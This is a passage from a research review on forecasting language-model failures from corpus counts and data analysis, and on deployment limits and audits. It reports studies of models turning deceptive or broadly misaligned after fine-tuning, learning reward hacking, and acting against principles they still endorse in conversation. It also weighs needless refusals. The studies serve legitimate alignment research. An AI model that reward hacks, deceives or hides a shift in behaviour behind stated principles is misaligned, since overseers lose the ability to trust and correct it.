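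The most rigorous test so far is by Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*. They fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and measured 16 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and flattery. Each forecast gave the probability that fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset would noticeably increase one kind of misbehaviour. They held back the five most capable models and some of the datasets, so the test questions covered both new models and new data.

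The forecasting system starts with an AI agent that searches the dataset and reports any harmful patterns. Another step scores how consistently the data encourages the misbehaviour in question and how broadly it encourages misbehaviour in general. A simple statistical model combines these scores with how often that misbehaviour emerged in earlier training runs and how often the target model showed it before fine-tuning.

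This system achieved an AUROC of 0.80, compared with 0.48 to 0.65 for leading language models that just read a sample of the data and gave a probability. About 22% of the test cases went wrong, so always forecasting 22% would have given a mean squared error of about 0.17. The system's error was 0.134, roughly a fifth lower. Given the same four figures, GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the cases nearly as well (AUROC 0.785), but its mean squared error was 0.206, worse than always forecasting 22%.

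The test only simulated an advance forecast, because all the models had already been trained, but it was much closer to a real forecast than fitting a curve to known results. The main weakness is that the system predicts misbehaviour as measured by multiple-choice questions. Chen and colleagues also used fine-tuning sets of only about 1,000 examples. Removing the training examples that the system flagged usually led models to choose fewer bad answers on those questions, but in longer conversations the benefit was too small to distinguish from chance.

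Some of the information needed to predict failures may lie in the questions users ask. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity on test questions before fine-tuning could help predict how misaligned its answers to them would be afterwards. This could help explain why narrow training affects answers to some questions much more than others.

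### Text about AI in the corpus

Pretraining text might also affect behaviour more directly. A corpus contains many stories and articles about AI systems that deceive people or seek power, and a model that learns to play the part of an AI assistant could copy that behaviour. The relevant count would be how much of this text the corpus contains.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by comparing four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. One was trained on ordinary text, and another on text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus artificial documents, about 1% of the total, that showed AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other. The researchers then described thousands of situations to the models and asked them to choose between a good and a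 bad action. The table gives the share of bad choices.

| Text about AI in the corpus | Situations covered by the artificial documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra text about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra text about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The hypothesis correctly predicted the direction of most of these changes before training, but not their size. Adding text about well-behaved AI had a far larger effect than adding text about badly behaved AI, which made no difference in situations the documents didn't cover. The filter removed most discussion of AI, good and bad, so the second row doesn't show that negative stories alone caused the difference.

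The order changed after all four models had gone through the same instruction and preference training. The model with extra text about badly behaved AI now made fewer bad choices than the one with ordinary text, so counting documents about misaligned AI would have ranked these two the wrong way round. The model with extra text about well-behaved AI remained the best. Timing also mattered, so the total amount of text was a poor guide to its effect. Adding examples of well-behaved AI only at the very end of pretraining produced almost as good a finished model (15.2% bad choices) as adding about ten times as many throughout (13.2%).

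*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) shows that a small amount of later data can reverse the effect. The researchers continued the pretraining of GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight model, on 190 million tokens about a fictional charter for assigning trading ships. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 decisions in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers replaced 164 of the fine-tuning decisions with ones that favoured profit, the model followed the charter 13% of the time. Both versions endorsed the charter about equally often in conversation, so asking the model about its principles would not have revealed the change.

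Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a similar split between words and behaviour. They added documents that presented reward hacking (exploiting loopholes in a task to get a high score) as acceptable, hoping that a model that later learned to reward hack would not become broadly misaligned. The models described reward hacking favourably but still became broadly misaligned. The documents steered later learning predictably when they introduced new associations, but not when they contradicted existing ones. To forecast behaviour, a developer would therefore need to know what the rest of the corpus had taught the model and what data would come later.

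The table compares the evidence for each type of failure.

| Failure | Statistic tried | Strength of the evidence | Forecast in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garbled output from rare tokens | Number of times the token appears | Strong | No, but a developer could do so before training |
| Errors on rare objects in pictures | Image and caption pairs that show the object | Strong for groups of concepts | Yes, but only that rare concepts would do worse |
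| Arithmetic errors | Number of times a number appears | Moderate; older models, and difficulty may explain part of it | No |
| Errors on ciphers and sorting | Probability of the answer and how common the task is | Moderate; tested up to o1-preview | Direction only |
| Biased medical answers | Co-occurrence of diseases and groups | Weak; bias also varies with model design | No |
| Unwanted traits after fine-tuning | Projection of the data on persona vectors | Moderate; two small models | Yes, as a ranking of training data |
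| Hidden preferences after fine-tuning | Average hidden state of the data | Weak; two of four forecasts were far off | Not strictly, because the researchers chose a setting by its results |
| Broad misbehaviour after fine-tuning | An AI system's reading of the data, with past rates | Moderate; AUROC of 0.80 | Simulated, on new models and datasets |
| Bad choices learned in pretraining | Amount of text about AI | Strong for an effect, weak for forecasting the finished model | Direction only, and later training reversed part of it |

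## Can counts tell a system when to search or decline to answer?

Counts can help a system decide when to search, but the resulting accuracy is often close to that of searching for every question. Counts are a riskier basis for declining to answer, because a needless refusal withholds a correct answer, while a needless search only takes a little extra time.

### Searching only for less popular subjects

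*When Not to Trust Language Models* tested an early rule of this kind. Most questions in existing benchmarks were about well-known subjects, so the paper introduced PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions of 16 types, made from facts chosen at random from the open database Wikidata. When the system searched, it added the best-matching Wikipedia paragraph to the question.

The table shows how searching changed the answers of GPT-3 davinci-003, the strongest model in the test.

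| | Right with search | Wrong with search |
|---|---|---|
| Right from memory | 24% | 10% |
| Wrong from memory | 17% | 49% |

Searching every time raised accuracy from 34% to 41%, but it also turned 10% of the answers from right to wrong. In those cases the retrieved paragraph contained an accepted answer only 14% of the time, so the search had mostly found the wrong text. A system that searched only when it helped would have scored 51%.

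The rule, called adaptive retrieval, is to search only if the subject's Wikipedia page views are below a cutoff. The researchers chose a separate cutoff for each relation, using questions they had set aside for this purpose. Popularity was strongly related to accuracy for questions about directors but not for questions about which country a place is in, probably because models can often guess the country from the name.

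The best version scored 46.5%, 5.3 percentage points above the best method without a cutoff. For popular subjects, this version had GPT-3 write its own background paragraph before answering, so its score isn't directly comparable with the 51%. Adaptive retrieval also cut the cost of using GPT-3 by up to half. On EntityQuestions, a benchmark with few popular subjects, it cut the cost by 15% with about the same accuracy.

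Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters gained much less, because they could answer so few questions from memory that searching was nearly always better. *When to Retrieve* (2024) repeated the method with Llama 2 7B and found that the best cutoff was 707,000 page views. With that cutoff, the system searched for 99.86% of the questions.

Entity frequency also doesn't measure how common the relation is. *Retrieval Helps or Hurts?* (2024) found that larger models can recall popular relations of less common entities, so a rule based only on entity frequency would trigger needless searches. The paper's system uses the frequencies of both the entity and the relation.

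Marina, Ivanov and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Independent Adaptive RAG*, tested similar rules with Llama 3.1 8B on 500 questions from each of six benchmarks. They trained classifiers to decide when to search, including one that used how often the question's entities appear in a large collection of text. The table shows the share of responses that contained the correct answer.

| Benchmark | Never search | Always search | Frequency rule | Questions searched under the rule | Perfect choices |
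|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 44.6% | 49.6% | 49.8% | 96% | 60.8% |
| SQuAD | 17.6% | 31.2% | 31.0% | 99% | 36.0% |
| TriviaQA | 63.6% | 61.0% | 63.2% | 4% | 73.6% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 31.8% | 37.4% | 37.4% | 84% | 50.0% |
| HotpotQA | 28.6% | 41.0% | 41.0% | 94% | 46.0% |
| MuSiQue | 10.6% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 96% | 16.4% |

The classifier mostly learned whether searching helps on a benchmark as a whole. It almost never searched on TriviaQA, where searching lowered accuracy, and searched for nearly everything on most of the others. Its clearest success was on 2WikiMultihopQA, where it skipped about one search in six without losing accuracy. Rules that used the model's own uncertainty and also searched only once were at most two points better on any benchmark, so the difficulty isn't specific to counts. The frequency rule also used less compute, because it needed no extra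 calls to the model.

### Checking each sentence as the model writes

Min and colleagues count in a training corpus instead of using page views, and they keep checking after the model has started to answer. Their system, QuCo-RAG, works as follows:

1. A small model picks out the entities in the question. If they average fewer than 1,000 mentions in OLMo 2's corpus, the system searches Wikipedia and puts the three best passages before the question.
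2. The main model writes a sentence, and the small model extracts the fact triples it states.
3. The system counts how often each triple's subject and object appear within 1,000 tokens of each other. If any pair has a count of zero, the system searches again and the main model rewrites the sentence.
4. The system repeats the last two steps until the answer is complete.

The second search uses only the subject and relation, leaving out the object because it may be false. For a question about the mother of the director of *Polish-Russian War*, the system searched for "Xawery Żuławski mother", without the invented name Anna Żuławski. Two rival methods, which search when the model's own signals suggest doubt, searched after the model had named the wrong director, Igor Maslennikov, and both put his name in the query. One of them had assigned the wrong name low uncertainty. A single search before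 answering found the right director but not his mother.

Min and colleagues tested the system on 1,000 questions from each of two benchmarks that require combining several facts. The table gives the exact-match score, which is the percentage of final answers that match the accepted answer. The best alternative is the highest-scoring of the other methods, which include answering without search.

| Model | 2WikiMultihopQA: best alternative | 2WikiMultihopQA: QuCo-RAG | HotpotQA: best alternative | HotpotQA: QuCo-RAG |
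|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 25.3 | 32.7 | 29.7 | 35.3 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 29.7 | 41.7 | 29.7 | 35.0 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 37.4 | 46.8 | 30.8 | 41.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 33.5 | 38.4 | 33.5 | 36.2 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 35.9 | 50.0 | 38.6 | 41.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 60.0 | 64.6 | 40.1 | 48.2 |
| GPT-5-chat | 51.0 | 59.7 | 42.9 | 48.4 |

For the OLMo 2 models, whose corpus supplied the counts, the gains range from 5 to 12 points. For the 7B model on 2WikiMultihopQA, removing only the check on the question lowered the score from 32.7 to 30.2, and removing only the check on the model's claims lowered it to 27.6. The model scored 20.1 with no search and 23.7 with one search for every question.

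### How much of the gain comes from the counts?

The first check looks worse when the same 1,000 questions from 2WikiMultihopQA are grouped by the average frequency of their entities. The last three columns show OLMo 2 7B's exact-match scores.

| Average mentions | Questions | No search | One search every time | QuCo-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 180 | 13% | 14% | 23% |
| 1 to 10 | 117 | 11% | 21% | 28% |
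| 11 to 50 | 119 | 13% | 25% | 27% |
| 51 to 100 | 66 | 27% | 18% | 35% |
| 101 to 500 | 198 | 23% | 21% | 33% |
| 501 to 1,000 | 71 | 30% | 41% | 39% |
| 1,001 to 5,000 | 141 | 24% | 29% | 42% |
| Over 5,000 | 108 | 26% | 30% | 43% |

Without search, the model answered 11% to 13% of the questions correctly when the entities averaged up to 50 mentions, and 23% to 30% above that, with no steady rise in either range. It did about as well between 51 and 1,000 mentions (25.4%) as above 1,000 (24.9%). A cutoff of 1,000 mentions therefore doesn't separate the questions this model can answer from those it can't.

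Searching only for the rarer questions wouldn't have helped the simple one-search system either. The model got 235 questions right when it searched for every one. It would have got 224 right if it had searched only for those below 1,000 mentions and answered the rest from memory. No other cutoff in the table gives more than 235.

Yet QuCo-RAG got about 276 right using only its first check, which triggered a search on roughly the same three-quarters of the questions. The choice of which questions to search on can't explain the 50 or so extra right answers. They may come from differences in how the two systems prompt the model or present the passages, which could also explain part of QuCo-RAG's lead over its rivals. Variation between runs probably doesn't explain the extra right answers, because a separate run of the full system differed by only about one point.

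The first check also depends little on the exact counts. The score stayed between 32.2 and 32.7 as the check's cutoff rose from 1,000 to 10 million mentions. Using the rarest or the most common entity in the question instead of the average changed the score by at most half a point. Min and colleagues rightly present this as evidence of robustness, but it also means that careful counting adds little at this stage.

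The evidence for the second check is better. Above 1,000 mentions, where the first check never triggers a search, QuCo-RAG still scored about 17 points higher than the model without search. A method that searched after every sentence scored only 21.1 overall, despite searching almost twice as often as QuCo-RAG. However, that method used the whole previous sentence as its query, including any false names in it. Min and colleagues don't report a cleaner test, which would keep QuCo-RAG's queries but trigger them at random, to separate the value of the counts from the value of a well-written query.

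The second check missed about half of the false sentences in the sample described earlier, mostly because the two entities do appear together but in a different relation. For such pairs, Min and colleagues tried also counting the exact phrase made of the subject, relation and object, and having the system search if the corpus doesn't contain it. This raised detection from 52% to 81% on HotpotQA and from 47% to 77% on 2WikiMultihopQA. Exact match rose by a little over two points on each, but the system ran 39% and 51% more searches, respectively. A true fact can be worded in many ways, so the exact phrase will often be missing for true claims too. The sample contained only false sentences, so it can't be used to estimate how many true ones the system would flag.

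### Closed models and models that search for themselves

QuCo-RAG also improved models from other developers, using OLMo 2's training corpus in place of their undisclosed ones. Min and colleagues attribute this to the overlap between large web corpora. But the gains could also come from the second check, which compares a claim with a large body of text and can expose a false one regardless of the model's training data. The results therefore don't show that OLMo 2's counts predict which facts GPT-5-chat can recall.

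Exact match makes some of these gains look larger than they are, because it gives no credit to a right answer with extra words. F1 gives partial credit for words shared with the reference answer. QuCo-RAG's lead on 2WikiMultihopQA shrinks from 8.7 points under exact match to 3.2 under F1 for GPT-5-chat, and from 4.6 to 1.0 for GPT-4.1.

Min and colleagues also let the two GPT models decide when to use OpenAI's web search tool. Compared with no search, GPT-5-chat's exact-match score fell from 50.1 to 48.3 on 2WikiMultihopQA and from 37.7 to 19.8 on HotpotQA. The researchers blame noisy web results and a search ability poorly suited to complex questions. But on 2WikiMultihopQA its F1 rose from 67.0 to 69.8, so the wording of its answers probably explains the lower exact-match score there. On HotpotQA, both measures fell sharply.

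GPT-5-chat is well behind current models, so this comparison is weak evidence of how well they search. If searching takes few resources and a model can ignore irrelevant results, a rule that reduces the number of searches is less useful. Checking the finished claims could still be useful, because Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 30% of cases even with web search in the *HalluHard* tests described earlier. The QuCo-RAG experiments don't show whether checking co-occurrence counts would catch the errors that remain after a strong model has searched.

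### Declining to answer

A system could use the same counts to decline to answer instead of searching. Min and colleagues suggest this as a future use but don't test it, and there seems to be no published test of declining to answer based on counts alone.

Their figures for OLMo 2 7B without search allow a rough estimate. The model answered 199 of the 1,000 questions correctly.

| Rule | Questions declined | Right answers withheld | Accuracy on the rest |
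|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 0 | 0 | 19.9% |
| Decline if entities average 50 mentions or fewer | 416 | 52 | 25.2% |
| Decline if they average 1,000 or fewer | 751 | 137 | 24.9% |

The cutoff of 1,000 would withhold more than two-thirds of the right answers, and three-quarters of the remaining answers would still be wrong. The cutoff of 50 is better on every measure, but the error rate is almost the same. These are hard questions for a small model, and the rule might work better on easier questions. But even on PopQA's 4,000 least popular questions, GPT-3 davinci-003 was right 19% of the time, so declining all of them would withhold about 760 right answers.

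Counts are more informative once the model has made a claim. In *Beyond Math and Code*, Fan, Hao and colleagues (2026) checked 700 sentences from Llama 3.1 8B's answers, grouped by how often each sentence's subject and object appear together in Wikipedia. When the count was zero, 24% of the sentences were correct, compared with 81% when it was 20 or more.

Suppose a model writes 1,000 sentences, of which 200 have a count of zero and 800 have a count of at least 20. At those error rates, 76% and 19%, 304 of the sentences are false. Deleting the 200 with zero counts would remove 152 false sentences, but also 48 true ones, nearly a quarter of the deletions. The share of false sentences would fall from 30% to 19%. The split between the groups is invented, and real answers would also include sentences with counts in between.

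Some of those mistakes come from the counting itself, because a search can miss an entity that appears under another name. *It's All Training* (2026) found that 302 of 600 Wikipedia article titles never appeared in a synthetic training corpus, but 62 of those 302 subjects appeared under another name. A rule that searched only for titles would wrongly treat those 62, about one in five of the 302, as never mentioned. Counts from an old corpus would also lead a system to decline questions about recent events, even if a newer model could answer them.

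A high count alone doesn't make an answer safe to give. Zhang and colleagues found that answers whose wording was extremely common in the corpus were often hallucinated, because they tended to be stock phrases. Among less common answers, which were more often real names, those with higher counts were more likely to be correct.

A system has the strongest reason to decline on a zero count when the name it is asked about doesn't exist. For *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) recombined parts of real names and terms to invent more than 62,000 others, such as "Battle for Wagner", and kept only those with no exact match in Dolma. They asked models about these inventions and counted any reply that didn't decline as a hallucination.

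Six widely used models were tested on invented names that had no matches in the corpus. They hallucinated 16% of the time when asked whether the thing existed and 33% when asked what it meant. The overall rate ranged from 7% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73% for Gemma 3 12B. A system that declined whenever a name had no matches would avoid all these errors, but only because the researchers used the same test to choose the names. It would also decline questions about real things that the corpus doesn't mention. Models that declined more often on invented names also tended to decline more often on real ones.

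Whether a model declines to answer depends heavily on its training. *It's All Training* compares two models on entities that appear in the synthetic corpus. Baguettotron-MoE declined to answer for about 59% of them and OLMoE for about 2%. Both models declined less often for these entities than for entities that never appear, so mentions matter. But the difference between the models is far larger than mention counts alone would suggest.

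Developers can teach a model to decline without using corpus counts. For *K2-Horizon* (2026), another model wrote questions from source passages. A review step then changed the target answer to "I don't know" for questions that depended on details specific to the source or its date. The developers also kept only the practice answers in which the model was fully correct or declined.

A system can also decline when the model's own confidence is low, but this works much better for some models than others. *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals* (2026) tested keeping only the 30% of answers in which the model was most confident. Accuracy rose from 92.7% to 98.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 but fell from 85.3% to 55.1% for DeepSeek-R1. Counts might help most with models like DeepSeek-R1, but nobody appears to have tested that.

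### Using the counts in training instead

Fan and colleagues, including QuCo-RAG's first author, used the counts during training instead of in the finished system. They used reinforcement learning, which trains a model using scores for its attempts. Each sentence loses 0.2 points if its subject and object never appear together in Wikipedia and gains 0.1 if they appear together at least 20 times. A correct final answer earns 2 points, and a wrong answer or a refusal loses 1. The much larger reward for the final answer limits the damage when a true but rare fact has a low count. After training, the model answers from memory and the system no longer needs the index.

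Training with the count rewards raised accuracy for all six models on all five benchmarks. Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy on TriviaQA was 57.8% before training, 59.6% after the same training without the count rewards, and 66.2% with them. The researchers ran each setting only once, but the gain is large. Adding a check on the relation, which had improved QuCo-RAG, lowered the trained model's accuracy on TriviaQA to 61.3%.

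On PopQA, the gain averaged 12 points for the most popular quarter of subjects and 7 for the least popular. The training may therefore mainly help a model use facts it has already learned. On SimpleQA, a benchmark of difficult factual questions, none of the four models in the main comparison reached 7% even after training. Because the training penalised refusals as heavily as wrong answers, it gave the models no incentive to decline questions they couldn't answer.

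## Could such forecasts guide deployment limits and human oversight?

Forecasts from corpus counts are good enough to suggest which subjects a developer should test first and which should always prompt a system to search. They are a weak guide to which answers a person should check and, on their own, a poor reason to keep a model out of a subject.

### What each decision needs

A company that offers a model could act on a forecast in three ways. It could block a subject, such as the tax law of small countries. It could allow the subject on a condition, such as requiring the model to search or to pass a test first. Or it could let the model answer everything and send selected answers to human reviewers.

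| Decision | Forecast it needs | Harm if the forecast is too pessimistic | Harm if the forecast is too optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block a subject | Average accuracy in the subject | Users lose answers that would have been right | The model gives many false answers in a subject that the company has treated as safe |
| Require search or testing | Average accuracy in the subject | Extra time and cost, and some right answers spoiled by bad search results | The system answers from memory where it should have searched |
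| Send answers to reviewers | The risk of each answer | Reviewers spend their time on right answers | False answers reach users unchecked |

Blocking a model's answers requires the most confidence in the forecast, because it removes right answers along with wrong ones. Suppose a false answer does three times as much harm as a right answer does good. Blocking is then better than letting the model answer only if its accuracy is below 75%. If the forecast is 30%, accuracy would be below that threshold even if the forecast were 20 points off. If the forecast is 70%, the same error could put accuracy above the threshold, so the company would have to test the model. Blocking also has to be better than letting the model search, which is harder to show.

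Some models fail at a task almost regardless of the subject. When Smith and colleagues asked Llama 3.2 1B for scholarly references, they could verify only 22 of the 215 it gave. Eight of its nine references on political science were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years of publication. Blocking a few rare topics would not make that model reliable enough to supply references.

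### Choosing answers for people to check

Suppose a model gives 10,000 answers, 2,000 of them are wrong, and reviewers have time to check 2,000 answers. If they choose at random, they will find about 400 errors, or 20% of the total. If they check the answers with the highest risk scores, the number they find depends on how well the score ranks wrong answers above correct ones.

To calculate it, we can assume that the scores of right and wrong answers both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with the same spread, and that wrong answers score d standard deviations higher on average. Then

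AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. An AUROC of 0.6 means that d is 0.36, and an AUROC of 0.8 means that d is 1.19. The reviewers check every answer that scores above a cutoff t, measured in standard deviations above the average right answer. For exactly 2,000 answers to exceed the cutoff,

2,000 × (1 − Φ(t − d)) + 8,000 × (1 − Φ(t)) = 2,000

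The first term is the number of errors the reviewers find. The cutoff is 0.92 for an AUROC of 0.6 and 1.16 for an AUROC of 0.8.

| AUROC of the score | Errors found in 2,000 checks | Share of all errors | Error rate among unchecked answers | Checks needed to find 80% of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (random choice) | 400 | 20% | 20% | 8,000 |
| 0.6 | 570 | 29% | 18% | 7,100 |
| 0.7 | 780 | 39% | 15% | 5,900 |
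| 0.8 | 1,020 | 51% | 12% | 4,500 |

Counts of the words in a question predicted errors with an AUROC of about 0.6 in the comparison described earlier. Reviewers who used such a score would find about 170 more errors than by choosing answers at random, which is worth having if the counts are already available. But they would still miss more than 1,400 errors, and the answers they didn't check would be only slightly more reliable than before. If the company or its users assumed the review had cleared those answers, it could do more harm than good.

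These figures assume that reviewers recognise every error they see. If they recognise only 80%, they would find about 460 errors with the score of 0.6, instead of 570. The figures also assume that scores follow a normal distribution, which real scores may not. Counting how often the two names in a claim appear together is especially informative when the count is zero. In the invented mix of 1,000 sentences described earlier, reviewers would find half of the errors by checking the 200 sentences with zero counts.

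Where a reliable outside record exists, looking up the answer works much better than estimating the risk that it is wrong. Smith and colleagues used a service that checks references against publication databases and sorts them into four groups, including one for cases that need human review. They compared the service's results with 301 human ratings, counting ambiguous references as not real.

| Result of the lookup | Ratings | Real references |
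|---|---|---|
| Verified | 75 | 75 |
| Verified, with an error | 61 | 61 |
| Needs a person | 66 | 14 |
| Unverified | 99 | 3 |

A person had to decide only 22% of the cases. The catalogue lookup handled the other 235 and got three wrong. Most claims can't be checked against such a catalogue, so a forecast is more useful for questions on topics such as local history than for references.

### Requiring search in a subject

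A university library that wants a 70-billion-parameter model to suggest references can decide when to require search without knowing which references will be false. Suppose it requires search on any topic where it expects the model's quality score to be below 0.5. Setting Smith and colleagues' formula equal to 0.5 gives the number of published works, S, at which a model with P billion parameters reaches that score:

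log₁₀ S = (5.19 − 1.48 log₁₀ P) / 0.46

For the 70-billion-parameter model, the cutoff is about 220,000 works. Climate change, with 1.2 million works, is above it. Mobile banking (18,000) and preventing school dropout in rural areas (32) are below it, so the library would require search for both. For a 405-billion-parameter model, the cutoff falls to about 780, and the library would require search only for the rural dropout topic.

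The cutoff is very uncertain. Changing the constant 5.19 by its standard error of 0.31 moves the cutoff almost fivefold in either direction, to about 47,000 or a little over one million. But each of the three topics stays on its side of the cutoff, so the library's decisions would not change. A rough forecast can therefore be enough for a deployment condition even when it is a poor estimate of accuracy.

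The library should still test the model on climate change before letting it answer without search, because models of the same size can differ greatly. For a model as strong as DeepSeek V4 Pro, the forecast might be useful only for choosing the rarest topics to test.

### What counts add to testing

A developer can count how often subjects appear in the corpus before there is a model to test. If the corpus contains little about a subject that users will need, the developer can add text or plan to require the model to use search. Smith and colleagues expect extra text to help most with concepts that the model almost recalls, and recommend search for those with far too little coverage. Their experiment didn't vary the training text, so the effect of adding text remains a prediction.

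Counts also don't depend on the model's confidence. Training can make a model sound more certain without changing how often the corpus mentions a drug or a town. In the test described earlier, keeping only DeepSeek-R1's most confident answers lowered accuracy, so a reviewer who checked only the less confident answers would have been checking the ones that were more often right. Counts also miss some errors, but these are at least partly different from the errors that confidence misses.

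These forecasts are probably most useful for directing testing. Suppose a developer wants to cover 1,000 subjects and has 5,000 test questions with verified answers. The developer would learn almost nothing about each subject from five questions, because at 50% accuracy the 95% margin of error is about 44 percentage points. Instead, the developer could use corpus counts to find the 45 subjects with the least text and ask 100 questions on each, which would reduce the margin to about ten points. Spreading the remaining 500 questions at random over the other 955 subjects would estimate the model's overall accuracy on them to within about four points. The random questions matter because choosing subjects by count alone would miss errors on common subjects, such as those caused by a better-known wrong answer.

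### Objections

Testing a finished model directly often takes less time and hardware than counting names in its training corpus. A model can answer 100 questions in minutes, whereas indexing a corpus as large as OLMo 3's takes days and a lot of hardware. The answers also reflect everything that affects accuracy, including later training. For one known subject, a developer should therefore run the test. But experts need time to write the questions and verify the answers, and they may be hard to find for obscure subjects, while one index can count any number of names. Counting is therefore most useful when there are too many subjects to test or no model to test yet.

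Corpus counts also don't measure how much harm an error would do. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of naming the wrong director for an obscure film and a 2% chance of giving a wrong dose for a common medicine. If the wrong director does 1 unit of harm and the wrong dose does 1,000, the expected harm is 0.6 units for the film and 20 for the medicine. A company that sent its reviewers to the rarest subjects would have them checking films. It can avoid this by multiplying the forecast risk by an estimate of the harm, which people would have to supply.

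Limits based on counts could also most restrict people whom the corpus already covers poorly. Text about smaller languages and poorer regions is scarce, so a uniform cutoff would block or restrict more of these people's questions. Some of the blocked answers would have been right, as with the Arabic questions that OLMo 7B answered correctly despite low counts. Smith and colleagues tested only English and warn that the relationship could shift substantially for languages with far less training text, so a cutoff fitted to English might be badly wrong for them.

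Leaving these users with false answers isn't fair either. A developer could instead use the same counts that would justify a block to decide where to add text, pay speakers of the language to write tests, or require search. Search is the least restrictive limit but only a partial solution, because a language with little text in the corpus probably also has few pages to find. In that case a clear warning may be better than a refusal, since the user may have no better source.

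Finally, developers could manipulate published counts. If a rule allowed a model to be used for a subject once the subject's main entities had 1,000 mentions each, a developer could copy the same pages until they reached that number. The copies would raise the counts but probably teach the model much less than new text would. Outsiders could also interfere, since a single web page that falsely pairs two names would defeat a check for zero co-occurrence in the next corpus that includes it.

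Counting distinct sources instead of mentions would make copying text a less effective way to inflate the counts, and auditors could keep the list of names secret. If a developer responds to a rule by adding varied and accurate text, the rule has had its intended effect. It is safest to use counts only to choose what to test and to base permission on the test results, because the developer would then gain much less from inflating the counts.

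### What the law requires developers to disclose

To make such forecasts, people outside the company that developed a model need counts from its training corpus. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what the summary must contain.

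For text, the developer chooses one of three size ranges: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. The Pile and OLMo 3's corpus would both fall into the middle range, although OLMo 3's is about 25 times larger. The developer must also describe the languages covered, name the large public datasets it used, and list the top 10% of websites by amount of text collected. Smaller companies can list fewer. The template doesn't require the developer to disclose the exact mix of sources, the documents themselves, or frequency data such as entity and co-occurrence counts.

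A summary of the training data could still support a few coarse forecasts. If it named the exact version of Common Crawl, outsiders could use counts from that version as a proxy for counts in the training data, though they wouldn't know what the developer had filtered out. A company could use the summary's description of languages to decide which ones to test before offering the model in a new country. The Commission similarly says the summaries may help companies that build on a model to assess the diversity of its data and take measures against discrimination.

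Many summaries provide less than the template requires. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, found only five summaries by 12 January 2026. By August there were 39, according to the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). The lab, where two of the paper's three authors work, reports that most developers mentioned Common Crawl without giving the version and that none listed the websites they had crawled.

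The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a later tracker, lists 80 summaries and 46 models that the lab believes lack one. It grades summaries from A+ to F for transparency and usefulness. Pleias, which makes the Baguettotron models, got A+ for both. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra got C+ and D+, and Anthropic's for Claude Fable 5.1 got C and D+. The grades mainly reflect how much the summaries help people such as copyright holders exercise their rights, so even a summary with an A+ may not help forecast errors.

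The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers of older ones have until 2 August 2027. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Stricter enforcement might lead developers to publish the missing lists of websites, but it can't make them publish counts that the template doesn't cover.

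California's AB 2013 does not help with such forecasts either, because it does not require developers to disclose how often their datasets mention a given subject. ETO AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* lists what the required "high-level summary" must cover, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the types of data and the size of the datasets in data points, which can be a general range. The first disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic were broad, according to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026).

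The AI company xAI is challenging even this limited duty in court. It asked a federal judge to stop California from enforcing the law against it, and the judge refused, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. An appeals court heard the case on 18 November 2026 and had published no decision by 28 November, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026).

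### What auditors would need

An auditor could see data that a company won't publish. In December 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The commitment carries out part of an accord they signed with the White House in September. It is voluntary and sets no date for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

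These audits may never use corpus counts. The companies' planned controls concern model alignment, including whether models access computer systems in unexpected ways, and counts predict such behaviour poorly. An auditor who wanted to forecast it from data would need to examine the examples used in later training, because the more successful methods analyse the content of those examples or run a model on them.

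An auditor could check factual reliability without a copy of the corpus if the company built a search index on its own machines and let the auditor submit names and receive counts. At seven bytes per token, an index for 10 trillion tokens would take about 70 TB, which is small for any of these companies. But unlimited searches could expose the text. Someone who can count any phrase can extend a phrase one word at a time, keeping whichever word still gives a match, until they have reconstructed a whole document. Restricting the auditor to names and pairs of names would greatly reduce that risk.

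The auditor would also need evidence that the index matches the model's training data. To check this, the auditor could draw random sequences from the training records and search for them in the index. The records would also show how many times the model was trained on each source and what data was used in later stages. The auditor should choose the names after the company has finalized the model, so that the company can't add text about them.

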